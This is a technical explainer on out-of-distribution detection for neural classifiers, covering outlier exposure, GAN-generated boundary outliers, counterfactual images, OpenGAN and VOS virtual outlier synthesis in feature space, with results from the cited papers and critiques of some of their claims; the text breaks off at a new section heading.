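# Synthesizing virtual outliers in feature space and with generative models

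## Why train a classifier on outliers that do not exist?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a classifier's training data, and usually from none of the classes it learned. Inputs that share the training data's distribution and classes are called in-distribution (ID). A network that sorts skin photographs into ten known diseases returns one of the ten for any picture, even if it shows an eleventh disease or something other than skin. An OOD detector flags such pictures so that a doctor or a more cautious procedure can take over.

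One way to improve a detector is to train the classifier on unfamiliar examples as well. Researchers can collect these examples or generate them. A synthetic outlier is any generated training example meant to represent OOD inputs. It may be an image, a sentence or a virtual outlier, which is a vector like those a network computes internally but doesn't correspond to any image or text.

### Confidence on unknown classes

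A neural classifier with K classes computes K numbers for each input, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. An even split over the classes would naturally indicate ignorance, but it requires nearly equal logits, and the exponential magnifies small differences. With two classes, a lead of 3 in the logits gives a confidence of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed high confidence to the exponential's fast growth. They fed random Gaussian noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

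Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many polytopes, and inside each one every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Once α is large enough, αx stays in a single polytope, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, but Hein and colleagues measured a similar tendency there. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs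 in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which holds a hundred other classes of object.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Those averages are too high, but a detector can use the difference between them. The detector computes a score for every input, and the classifier abstains when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability, a post-hoc score, which means an engineer can compute it from a trained classifier without retraining. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, and a common choice is to accept 95% of ID inputs.

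The experiments use two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at that 95% threshold, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance. Suppose a ten-class classifier receives 20 ID inputs, of which fifteen score 0.99, four score 0.70 and one scores 0.50. It also receives five OOD inputs, which score 0.90, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%, and one of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC compares every ID input with every OOD input, which makes 100 pairs. The ID input scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs for the OOD input at 0.90, in 19 of 20 for each of those at 0.65 and 0.60, and in all 20 for each of those at 0.40 and 0.30. The total is 93 pairs, so AUROC is 93%.

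Better scores than the softmax maximum exist. The probabilities do not change if the same number is added to every logit, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and that level carries information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept it by using the energy score:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher energy suggests that an input is OOD. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two signals partly cancel in the softmax score. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had nearly equal softmax confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which implies top logits of about 11.2 and 7.1. Over six OOD test sets, switching from softmax to energy lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0%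 to 33.0%, so about a third of the OOD inputs were still accepted as ID. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

### Outlier exposure and its price

A post-hoc score can only exploit whatever ordinary training happened to leave in the network. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changes the training. The classifier learns its normal task and, at the same time, learns to be unsure on a set of auxiliary outliers:

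loss = classification loss on ID data + λ × cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the output on outliers

The added term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the probability 1/K. For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Ten epochs of fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, although none of the test outliers had appeared in training. An SVHN classifier trained against photographs of natural scenes even became better at rejecting emojis. Liu and colleagues replaced the uniform target with two energy margins, penalising ID inputs whose energy is above one and outliers whose energy is below the other. On their benchmark, the average FPR95 was 33.0% for the energy score without training outliers, 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy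 version. These figures are not comparable with the FPR95 of Hendrycks and colleagues, who count OOD inputs as the positive class and therefore measure the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

With gains of that size, generating outliers needs a justification. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that real outliers are easy and cheap to collect in some known deployment settings. In other settings, each task needs its own collection. The resolution of Tiny Images was too low for those images to serve as outliers for larger photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. For text, they used Wikipedia sentences after filtering out poor ones. Preparing the text outliers to resemble the ID text more closely improved detection markedly. Without that step,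 a network can separate the two sets by a superficial cue and learn little about novelty.

Overlap with other datasets is another problem with real outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every Tiny Image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets, and removed the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. They said they did this to keep training outliers separate from test outliers. Overlap with the known classes is also harmful, because a photograph of a cat in the outlier set trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about cats. Deleting exact copies is simple, but finding every other cat photograph in a web collection is much harder.

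Nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier will meet. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes modelling every possible unknown distribution as intractable, and a wrong guess can make detection worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure on SVHN house numbers. Its FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on SVHN, but rose from 86.4% to 90.1% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, and from 86.0% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes. By contrast, an SVHN classifier trained against CIFAR-10 photographs rejected virtually everything from the unseen sets. House numbers seem to cover very few of the ways in which a photograph can be unfamiliar.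 Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that variety mattered more than quantity. Cutting the Tiny Images to 50,000 barely affected detection, whereas a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly gained from CIFAR-10 as its only source of outliers.

### Where the outliers should lie

Generating outliers removes the need to collect them, but someone still has to decide where in the input space to put them, and they cannot fill all of it. Lee and colleagues illustrated the problem with two classes of points in a plane, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, inside the box [−50, 50]². The classifier was a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 500 units. Its loss added a penalty on the outliers to the usual classification term. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output, which differs from the penalty in outlier exposure only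 by a constant.

They ran the experiment twice, with 100 training outliers each time. When the outliers came from the whole box [−50, 50]², the classifier remained overconfident near the ID data. When they came from the smaller box [−20, 20]², which surrounds the data more tightly, the classifier was confident on the data and had no confidence anywhere else in the large box, even in the wide outer margin where it had no training outliers.

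Part of the effect comes from how densely the points cover each box. The larger box has 6.25 times the area of the smaller one, so the same 100 points are spread 6.25 times more thinly. Lee and colleagues expected that enough extra points from the larger box would have produced the same good result. But the number needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. With the same side lengths in ten dimensions, the ratio of volumes would be about 9,500, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

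The rest of the argument is a hypothesis that a network trained to have low confidence at the edge of the ID data will also have low confidence farther out, where there are no training examples. Lee and colleagues offered this as an intuition. If it holds, a generator only needs to cover a thin shell around the data, which is a far smaller task than covering everything else. Lee and colleagues therefore designed a generative adversarial network to produce boundary samples, which are points at the low-density edge of the ID data.

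The box experiment is two-dimensional, which makes it weak evidence about images, and results on real images only partly agree with it. Hein and colleagues tested what happens when the training outliers lie far from the known classes. Half of every training batch consisted of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. A CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on the noise fell to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. On SVHN, whose images are plainly different from the known classes (far-OOD), it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble the known classes (near-OOD), it stayed at 0.76. The low confidence on distant noise did not extend to these closer outliers, which is what one would expect from the box experiment.

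The evidence for spreading outward is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the difficult outliers in their collection. Detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise, and they concluded that examples close to the ID data are not necessarily sufficient for training a detector. The theorem on ReLU networks also implies that no choice of training outliers can keep such a network's confidence low at every distance. Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after training on noise that an optimiser had altered to produce high confidence. Training on the altered noise moved the overconfidence farther out for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where the median was 9.9 both times.

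### Learning a density threshold

More formally, detection can be treated as estimating a level set, the region where a probability density lies below a given value. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) chooses a threshold β so that the region where p(x), the density of the ID data, is at most β contains 5% of the ID probability. It defines an input as OOD exactly when it falls in that region. If points drawn from p are labeled "outlier" in this low-density tail and "ID" elsewhere, the two groups do not overlap, and the best possible classifier places its boundary where p(x) = β, whatever the proportions of the two groups. A network that learns to separate the tail from the rest of the ID data therefore learns a density threshold without having to output a density.

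For a standard normal distribution on a line, the tail begins at 1.96 on either side of zero, where the density is about 0.058. A classifier that learns this boundary and extends it sensibly will also reject an input at 6, although it will almost never have trained on one. Half of the tail examples lie between 1.96 and 2.24 from zero, and everything further out depends on extrapolation. The level-set view therefore assumes that low confidence spreads outward and does not prove it.

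The training outliers need not come from the tail. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that a binary classifier trained to separate normal data from uniformly distributed artificial examples is also a consistent estimator of a density level set, because the ideal classifier compares p(x) with a constant. But consistency is a property in the limit of unlimited data, and the experiment with 100 points in the larger box shows how little it guarantees for a small sample, even in the plane. The review ranks true anomalies as the most informative kind of negative example, auxiliary collections next, and artificial examples last.

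Estimating p for whole images is difficult, and Tao and colleagues consider synthesis more tractable in feature space, the space of vectors that a network computes just before its final classification layer. In either space, the level-set view assumes that novel inputs have low density, so an unfamiliar input that falls among dense ID data will be mistaken for ID.

The methods based on these ideas fall into five families. Some need only the ID data, while others rely on a generator pretrained on a much larger collection of images or text. Lu and colleagues classify synthesis as an approach that uses only ID data. That is fair for a generative adversarial network trained on the ID images, but less accurate for a method such as SHIFT, which uses one pretrained model to remove the known object from a training photograph and another, a diffusion model, to fill the gap. SHIFT doesn't require anyone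 to collect outliers, but it relies on information from outside the ID data about what else could appear in the photograph.

| Family | What it generates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a generative adversarial network at the edge of the data | Image | ID data only |
| Samples from low-density regions of feature space | Vector | ID data only |
| Samples from a diffusion model | Image | A pretrained generator |
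| Altered training images | Image | ID data only, though some methods add a pretrained generator |
| Machine-written sentences | Sentence | Usually a pretrained generator (a language model) |

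## Can a GAN generate the samples a classifier should doubt?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator D receives a real or a generated image and outputs an estimate of the probability that it is real. Both networks share one loss:

GAN loss = mean of log D(x) over ID images + mean of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

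Training adjusts D to raise this sum and G to lower it. For a fixed generator, the optimal discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the ID data and q the density of the generated images. The two networks reach equilibrium when q equals p and D outputs ½ everywhere. A perfectly trained GAN therefore reproduces the ID data, which makes it useless as a source of outliers. Lee and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the generator out of regions where the ID data is dense.

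### The joint objective

Their method trains a classifier, a generator and a discriminator together on a sum of three terms:

joint loss = classification loss on ID images + β × mean of KL(U ‖ P) over generated images + GAN loss

The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy. The middle term is the penalty from the box experiment, now applied to generated images. P is the classifier's output and U the uniform distribution over the K classes:

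KL(U ‖ P) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The divergence is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. With ten classes, an output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives a divergence of 1.85. An output of 0.991 for one class and 0.001 for each of the others gives 3.92. The weight β sets how much this term counts.

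Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the first two terms, which together form the confidence loss, and the generator to reduce the last two. The divergence is in both pairs, so the classifier learns to be unsure about generated images while the generator learns to produce images the classifier is unsure about.

The last two terms penalise the generator for different kinds of images. If it produces an image from the dense part of the ID data, the classifier is confident and the divergence is large. If it produces an image far from the data, the discriminator easily recognises it as generated, and the GAN loss for that image is near its maximum. For an image at the edge of the data, both penalties can be moderate.

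This argument assumes that the classifier already has low confidence outside the data, which is what the training is meant to achieve. Lee and colleagues also justify the divergence term with the approximation p(x) ≈ exp(KL(U ‖ P)), which treats low confidence as a proxy for low density. The approximation can't hold literally, because the divergence is never negative, which makes the right-hand side at least 1 everywhere. It is also misleading between classes, since a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 may be common in the data and still get a low-confidence prediction.

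### Alternating updates and the claim of convergence

Each round of training draws new batches of ID images and random vectors and makes three updates:

1. The discriminator takes a step up the gradient of the GAN loss.
2. The generator takes a step down the gradient of the GAN loss plus β times the divergence.
3. The classifier takes a step down the gradient of the confidence loss.

The objective need not fall from one round to the next, although Lee and colleagues say this procedure "monotonically decreases the objective function" and is therefore guaranteed to converge. The discriminator is updated by gradient ascent, which pushes the objective up. The other two updates use gradient descent, but they can also raise the objective because each estimates its gradient from a small batch.

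A much simpler min-max problem shows what can happen. In it, x moves to lower f(x, y) = xy and y moves to raise it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Suppose the pair starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 1, and y moves before x, just as the discriminator moves before the generator. The pair goes to (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1), then returns to (1, 0) and repeats the loop forever, while f keeps dropping to −1 and rising back to 0. Smaller steps give a smoother path that also never settles at the equilibrium.

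The example shows only that the argument doesn't guarantee that the networks settled, though they may have. Lee and colleagues stopped training them after 100 passes through the data.

### Detection results

For the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained 13-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives 100% minus FPR95, which is the percentage of OOD images detected using the maximum softmax probability. In the column for real outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with SVHN images as outliers, and the SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 images.

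| Known classes | OOD test set | Ordinary training | Real outliers | GAN samples | GAN samples with pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (seen in training) | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (seen in training) | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
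| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

GAN samples improved detection on all six pairs. They were most useful for the CIFAR-10 classifier, where training against real SVHN images had improved detection only on SVHN. For the SVHN classifier, real CIFAR-10 photographs worked better than GAN samples on every test set. Classification accuracy hardly changed, rising from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and staying at 93.8% on SVHN.

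As a control, Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on samples from an ordinary GAN. This often improved detection, presumably because an imperfect GAN sometimes accidentally generates samples outside the dense regions of the data, but the modified GAN did better in every case.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, AUROC on LSUN was 40.7%, which is worse than chance. Training with GAN samples raised it to 75.1%, but the classifier still accepted 61% of LSUN images as ID. The CIFAR-10 baseline of Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 89.3% without any training outliers, although it used a different network and different test sets. Some of the gain from GAN samples may therefore reflect how weak the original classifier was.

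Lee and colleagues also used real outliers to tune the method. They set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and used them to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate from 126 combinations. They then reported the best test result for each method. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't tune a classifier this way, so the figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

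### High confidence beyond the edge

The method relies on low confidence spreading from the edge of the data to everything outside it. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The training outliers were close to the two clusters, and the test points came from the box [−50, 50]². After training with the confidence loss, the network was still highly confident on many points far from the data. Lee and colleagues had seen low confidence throughout the same box in their earlier experiment, but their training outliers filled a smaller box around the data. When Vernekar and colleagues spread the training outliers over the whole large box, the confidence loss worked well too.

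The theorem on ReLU networks explains the failure. Far from the data, the fastest-growing logit determines the prediction, and if the network has only known classes, that logit must belong to one of them. Vernekar and colleagues proposed adding a reject class and training the network to assign outliers to it. If the reject class's logit grows fastest in every direction, the network assigns distant points to that class with high confidence. This happened on their test data, but they could not prove that training always finds such a solution.

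Lee and colleagues had already tried adding a reject class to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using real SVHN images as the training outliers. The network recognised 99.6% of SVHN images as outliers and none of the images from TinyImageNet or LSUN. Vernekar and colleagues suggested that the generated outliers might have followed the boundary poorly, but the outliers in this comparison were real images. The result shows that a reject class can overfit to a narrow collection of outliers, and leaves open how well one would work if trained on outliers all around the data.

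*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) instead trains the generator to produce images that differ from the training data but receive confident predictions, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss is almost the same as before. The main change is that the generator and discriminator maximise it while the classifier minimises it. This trains the generator to find the classifier's overconfident mistakes, wherever they occur, and to find others as the classifier corrects them.

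The generator's loss uses the reversed divergence, KL(P ‖ U), which equals log K minus the entropy of the classifier's output. It can't exceed log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes, whereas KL(U ‖ P) has no upper limit. The classifier still minimises KL(U ‖ P), which gives stronger gradients.

On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the original method generated what looked like complete characters, while the variant generated clear but incomplete pieces of them. The variant detected pictures of clothing almost as well as a classifier trained on those pictures as outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Sricharan and Srivastava report that the variant's AUROC, averaged over SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN, was about 12% higher than the original method's. Low confidence doesn't have to spread as far in this approach, because the training samples can come from well beyond the edge.

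### Gaps in the boundary

Samples at the boundary of the data can teach a classifier to be unsure only near the parts of the boundary they cover. In a plot by Lee and colleagues, their generator's samples surrounded two Gaussian clusters, whereas an ordinary GAN's samples filled the clusters. The classifier in that demonstration had already learned to be unsure on points drawn from a box around the data, so it could guide the generator to the boundary from the start, but nobody has those points in a real application.

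Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without this preparation, training all three networks together. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary. The same happened in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere. This happens because the divergence is small wherever the classifier is unsure, so a generator can keep it small by producing samples in just one such place. No term in the loss rewards covering the whole boundary, since the GAN term rewards only covering the data. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions, which is plausible, though neither experiment measured coverage on images.

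The pull-away term in the table above is meant to make the generated images more varied. It is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of generated images, so reducing it pushes them apart. For CIFAR-10, adding the term raised detection by about ten percentage points on TinyImageNet and LSUN, but halved detection on SVHN, to slightly below the level of ordinary training. Lee and colleagues considered the gains too small and uncertain to justify the more complicated training, and left the term optional.

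A second paper by Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. This model has an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector, its latent code, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code and the class label. The decoder's possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the codes in this experiment had 8 numbers, so at any point on the manifold, 8 directions run along it and 776 are perpendicular to it.

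One set of outliers lies off the manifold. To make each one, the method computes the Jacobian of the decoder at a training image (the derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the latent code), then moves the image between 0.1 and 1.0 units in a random direction perpendicular to all the Jacobian's columns. This mostly changes the background. The other set lies on the manifold but outside the dense part of a class. For each class, the method fits a Gaussian to the latent codes of the training images, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of those codes, and decodes random points on its surface. This mostly changes the object itself. The method then trains a classifier with a reject class on both sets.

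The table below compares FPR95 on some of the pairs that Vernekar and colleagues tested. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Known classes | OOD test set | Ordinary training | GAN samples | Autoencoder samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
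| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

On three of these four pairs, the GAN method was slightly worse than training without outliers. The autoencoder method was far better on most pairs, but it did not help a classifier for the digits 0 to 4 recognise the digits 5 to 9. Vernekar and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that their samples cover the boundary better. They may be right, but they changed the generator and added a reject class at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They also tested only greyscale images and left CIFAR and ImageNet for later work. Covering 776 perpendicular directions around every training image would take very many samples, although a few per image were enough in these experiments.

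### Counterfactual images

*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) also starts each outlier from a training image. The paper addresses open-set recognition, in which a system has to classify inputs from known classes and flag those from unknown ones. Each counterfactual image shows what a training image would look like if it belonged to no known class but otherwise changed as little as possible.

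They combined a GAN with an encoder, so that every training image x has a latent code from which the generator can approximately reconstruct it. The reconstruction loss also discourages mode collapse, the tendency of a GAN to produce only a few kinds of image. To make an outlier, the method starts from the code of a random training image and follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps to reduce

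squared distance from the code of x + log(1 + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

where the zₖ are the logits that an ordinary classifier computes for the decoded image. The first part keeps the result similar to x. The second is the classification loss that the image would incur if its correct label were an additional "unknown" class with a logit of zero, and it falls as the logits of the known classes fall. In terms of the energy score, the search moves towards higher energy. Because it changes the latent code and not the pixels directly, the result usually remains a plausible picture. A direct search over pixels tends to find adversarial examples, in which tiny changes alter the prediction without making the object look any different.

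Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images, labelled them as an extra class, and trained a new classifier starting from the old one's weights. They averaged the results over five random divisions of each dataset into known and unknown classes. With six known classes and four unknown, AUROC rose from 67.7% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10, from 88.6% to 91.0% on SVHN and from 97.8% to 98.8% on MNIST. With 20 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes known, it rose only from 57.7% to 58.6%. These gains are consistent but small. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across divisions was 3.8 percentage points, partly because some divisions are harder for every method.

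The search improved on G-OpenMax, an older method that mixes the latent codes of two known images and keeps the result if the classifier is unsure about it. The version of G-OpenMax that Neal and colleagues built for comparison helped on digits but scored 67.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ordinary classifier. They suggest that a mixture of two digits often looks like an unfamiliar digit, while a mixture of two animals is less likely to look like any real object.

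### Keeping the discriminator

These GAN methods all use the generated images to train a separate classifier, after which the discriminator is no longer needed. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) instead uses the discriminator itself as the OOD detector, since it already learns to give high values to ID data and low values to generated images. Real outliers, if available, can be added to the generated ones as negative examples.

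Earlier attempts to use a discriminator in this way had worked poorly, and the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN would be useless as a detector. Training rarely gets that far, but Kong and Ramanan found that the best detectors came from partway through training and that training longer didn't reliably help. How well the discriminator separated real from generated examples also didn't predict how well it would separate known from unknown classes. They therefore saved the network at many points during training and chose the version that worked best on a validation set of real outliers. This makes detection less dependent on convergence, but it means the method still needs some real outliers.

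Kong and Ramanan also moved the GAN into the feature space of an ordinary classifier. The generator produces feature vectors, typically of 512 numbers, so its outputs are virtual outliers. The generator and discriminator can be small, about 2 megabytes each, because they don't have to model pixels. When Kong and Ramanan used 20 known TinyImageNet classes and only generated negatives, AUROC was 79.5% for a GAN on pixels and 90.7% for one on features. They measured both values on the validation data they had used to choose the discriminator, so both are probably too high.

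A second experiment used one outlier dataset to select or train a model and another to test it. All 200 TinyImageNet classes were known, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. Over the twelve combinations, a discriminator trained on features with only generated negatives averaged an AUROC of 98.0%, while a binary classifier trained on the same features with real outliers averaged 89.3%. Adding real outliers to the generated ones gave no improvement. Although most of the test sets were far-OOD, a handful of narrow datasets seem to be enough to choose a good discriminator, even when they are a poor source of training outliers.

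Kong and Ramanan got a different result when they tried to find unknown objects within Cityscapes photographs. The known classes were 19 kinds of object or surface, and the outliers were pixels belonging to anything else, such as strollers. These objects appear in the same scenes as the known ones, which probably makes them harder to separate. Generated features alone gave an AUROC of 70.9%, below the 72.1% of the ordinary softmax score, and generated pixels gave 54.9%. Adding real outlier pixels from only ten photographs to the generated features gave 76.1%. A binary classifier trained with real outliers from the full training set and no generated examples reached 86.1%, and adding generated features raised this to 88.5%.

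## How does VOS sample outliers from a Gaussian model of the features?

Kong and Ramanan trained a GAN to generate feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. A trained classifier tends to gather the features of each class into a cluster, which may be simple enough to describe without a GAN. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, describes each cluster with a Gaussian distribution and uses unlikely draws from it as outliers. The method needs no generator, discriminator or outside data, and it runs while the classifier is training.

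Du and colleagues developed VOS mainly for object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in an image and classify what is inside. The detector computes a feature vector for each box, so it can accept the cars in a street scene and reject a moose beside them. For image classification, the box is the whole image.

### Fitting the Gaussians

VOS assumes that the features of class k follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread around the mean in each direction, so sharing it gives every class's cluster the same shape and size. This is a strong assumption, but it lets VOS estimate Σ from all the classes together.

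The features change whenever the network does, and recomputing them for the whole training set after every update would be far too slow. VOS therefore keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. Once the queues are full, each training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of ID examples through the network. Add each feature vector to the queue for its class and drop the oldest one.
2. Average the vectors in each queue to estimate μₖ. Subtract these means from the stored vectors and estimate Σ from what remains, pooling all classes.
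3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian.
4. Keep the least likely of the 10,000 and discard the rest.
5. Pass the kept vectors through the network's final layer and train on the resulting logits as outliers.

The log density of a draw v from class k is

log p(v) = constant − ½ (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μₖ)

The product on the right is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far v lies from the mean relative to the spread of the features in that direction. The least likely draw is therefore the one with the largest distance. Formally, the outliers come from the region where the density is below a threshold ε, but choosing ε directly would be awkward because the densities are so small. For a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the density is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰⁹ even at the mean. VOS avoids this choice by ranking the draws.

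PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, has 20 classes, so each step makes 200,000 draws and keeps 20. VOS compares each draw only with the Gaussian it came from, so if an outlier for one class landed in another class's cluster, no step would catch the mistake.

Du and colleagues used queues of 1,000 vectors per class for PASCAL-VOC and 300 for BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes in which some classes are rare. They introduced the outliers only after two thirds of the training, because the features do not form usable clusters at the start. They chose these settings using PASCAL-VOC images with added speckle noise as a stand-in for OOD data, which kept the real test outliers out of the tuning. Introducing outliers after 2,000 of the 18,000 training steps gave an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 83.4% after 12,000. Shortening the queues from 1,000 vectors to 50 lowered the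 AUROC to 77.0%. Queue lengths in between gave irregular results, with 400 doing worse than 200, so small differences among the settings probably mean little.

### The loss and the test-time score

VOS trains the network to give ID inputs low energy and virtual outliers high energy. For object detection, it uses a weighted version of the energy score:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(zₖ)

The network learns the weights wₖ, which help when some classes are much more common than others. A small network φ, with one hidden layer of 512 units, then turns the energy into a number that should be positive for outliers and negative for ID inputs. The uncertainty loss is

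mean of log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) over virtual outliers + mean of log(1 + exp(φ(E(x)))) over ID inputs

This is the ordinary logistic loss for a two-class classifier. An outlier with φ = 3 has a loss of 0.05, and one with φ = −3 has a loss of 3.05. For ID inputs, the two losses are swapped. The full training loss is the detector's usual loss plus β times the uncertainty loss, with β = 0.1.

Du and colleagues also give a simpler version that counts errors. It adds 1 for every outlier with energy above zero and 1 for every ID input with energy at or below zero. Minimising that count would give outliers low energy and ID inputs high energy, the opposite of what the surrounding text describes. The logistic form has the right signs. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on VOS, reprints the count with the same inequalities.

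The argument for using energy is that the negative energy equals the log density of the inputs, up to an unknown term. Ordinary training does not establish this link, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the classification loss unchanged. The uncertainty loss does change, so training with it influences the overall level of the logits.

At test time, the score is the estimated probability that an input is ID:

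P(ID) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(x))))

The detector rejects an object when this probability is too low. In practice the energy alone can serve as the score. The commands for testing CIFAR-10 classifiers in the VOS code's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, use the energy. If φ always rises with energy, both scores rank inputs identically and give the same AUROC and FPR95. This holds for the logistic regression that Du and colleagues originally used as φ, provided its slope is positive. The small network that later replaced it, with slightly better results, could in principle learn a function that both rises and falls as energy increases.

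On PASCAL-VOC with OOD objects from COCO, the logistic loss gave an FPR95 of 47.5%, and the energy margins of Liu and colleagues gave 49.8% with the same virtual outliers. The difference was larger on BDD-100k, where the logistic loss gave 44.3% and the energy margins 54.3%. Assigning the outliers to an additional reject class, as Vernekar and colleagues had proposed for generated images, gave 65.3% on PASCAL-VOC, worse than the 56.9% from using the energy score with no outliers.

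The loss's weight β must be chosen carefully, although Du and colleagues describe the loss as free of hyperparameters because it has no margins to tune. In the tests with speckle noise, raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 77.5%, and the largest value they tried also ruined ordinary object detection.

### Distance in many dimensions

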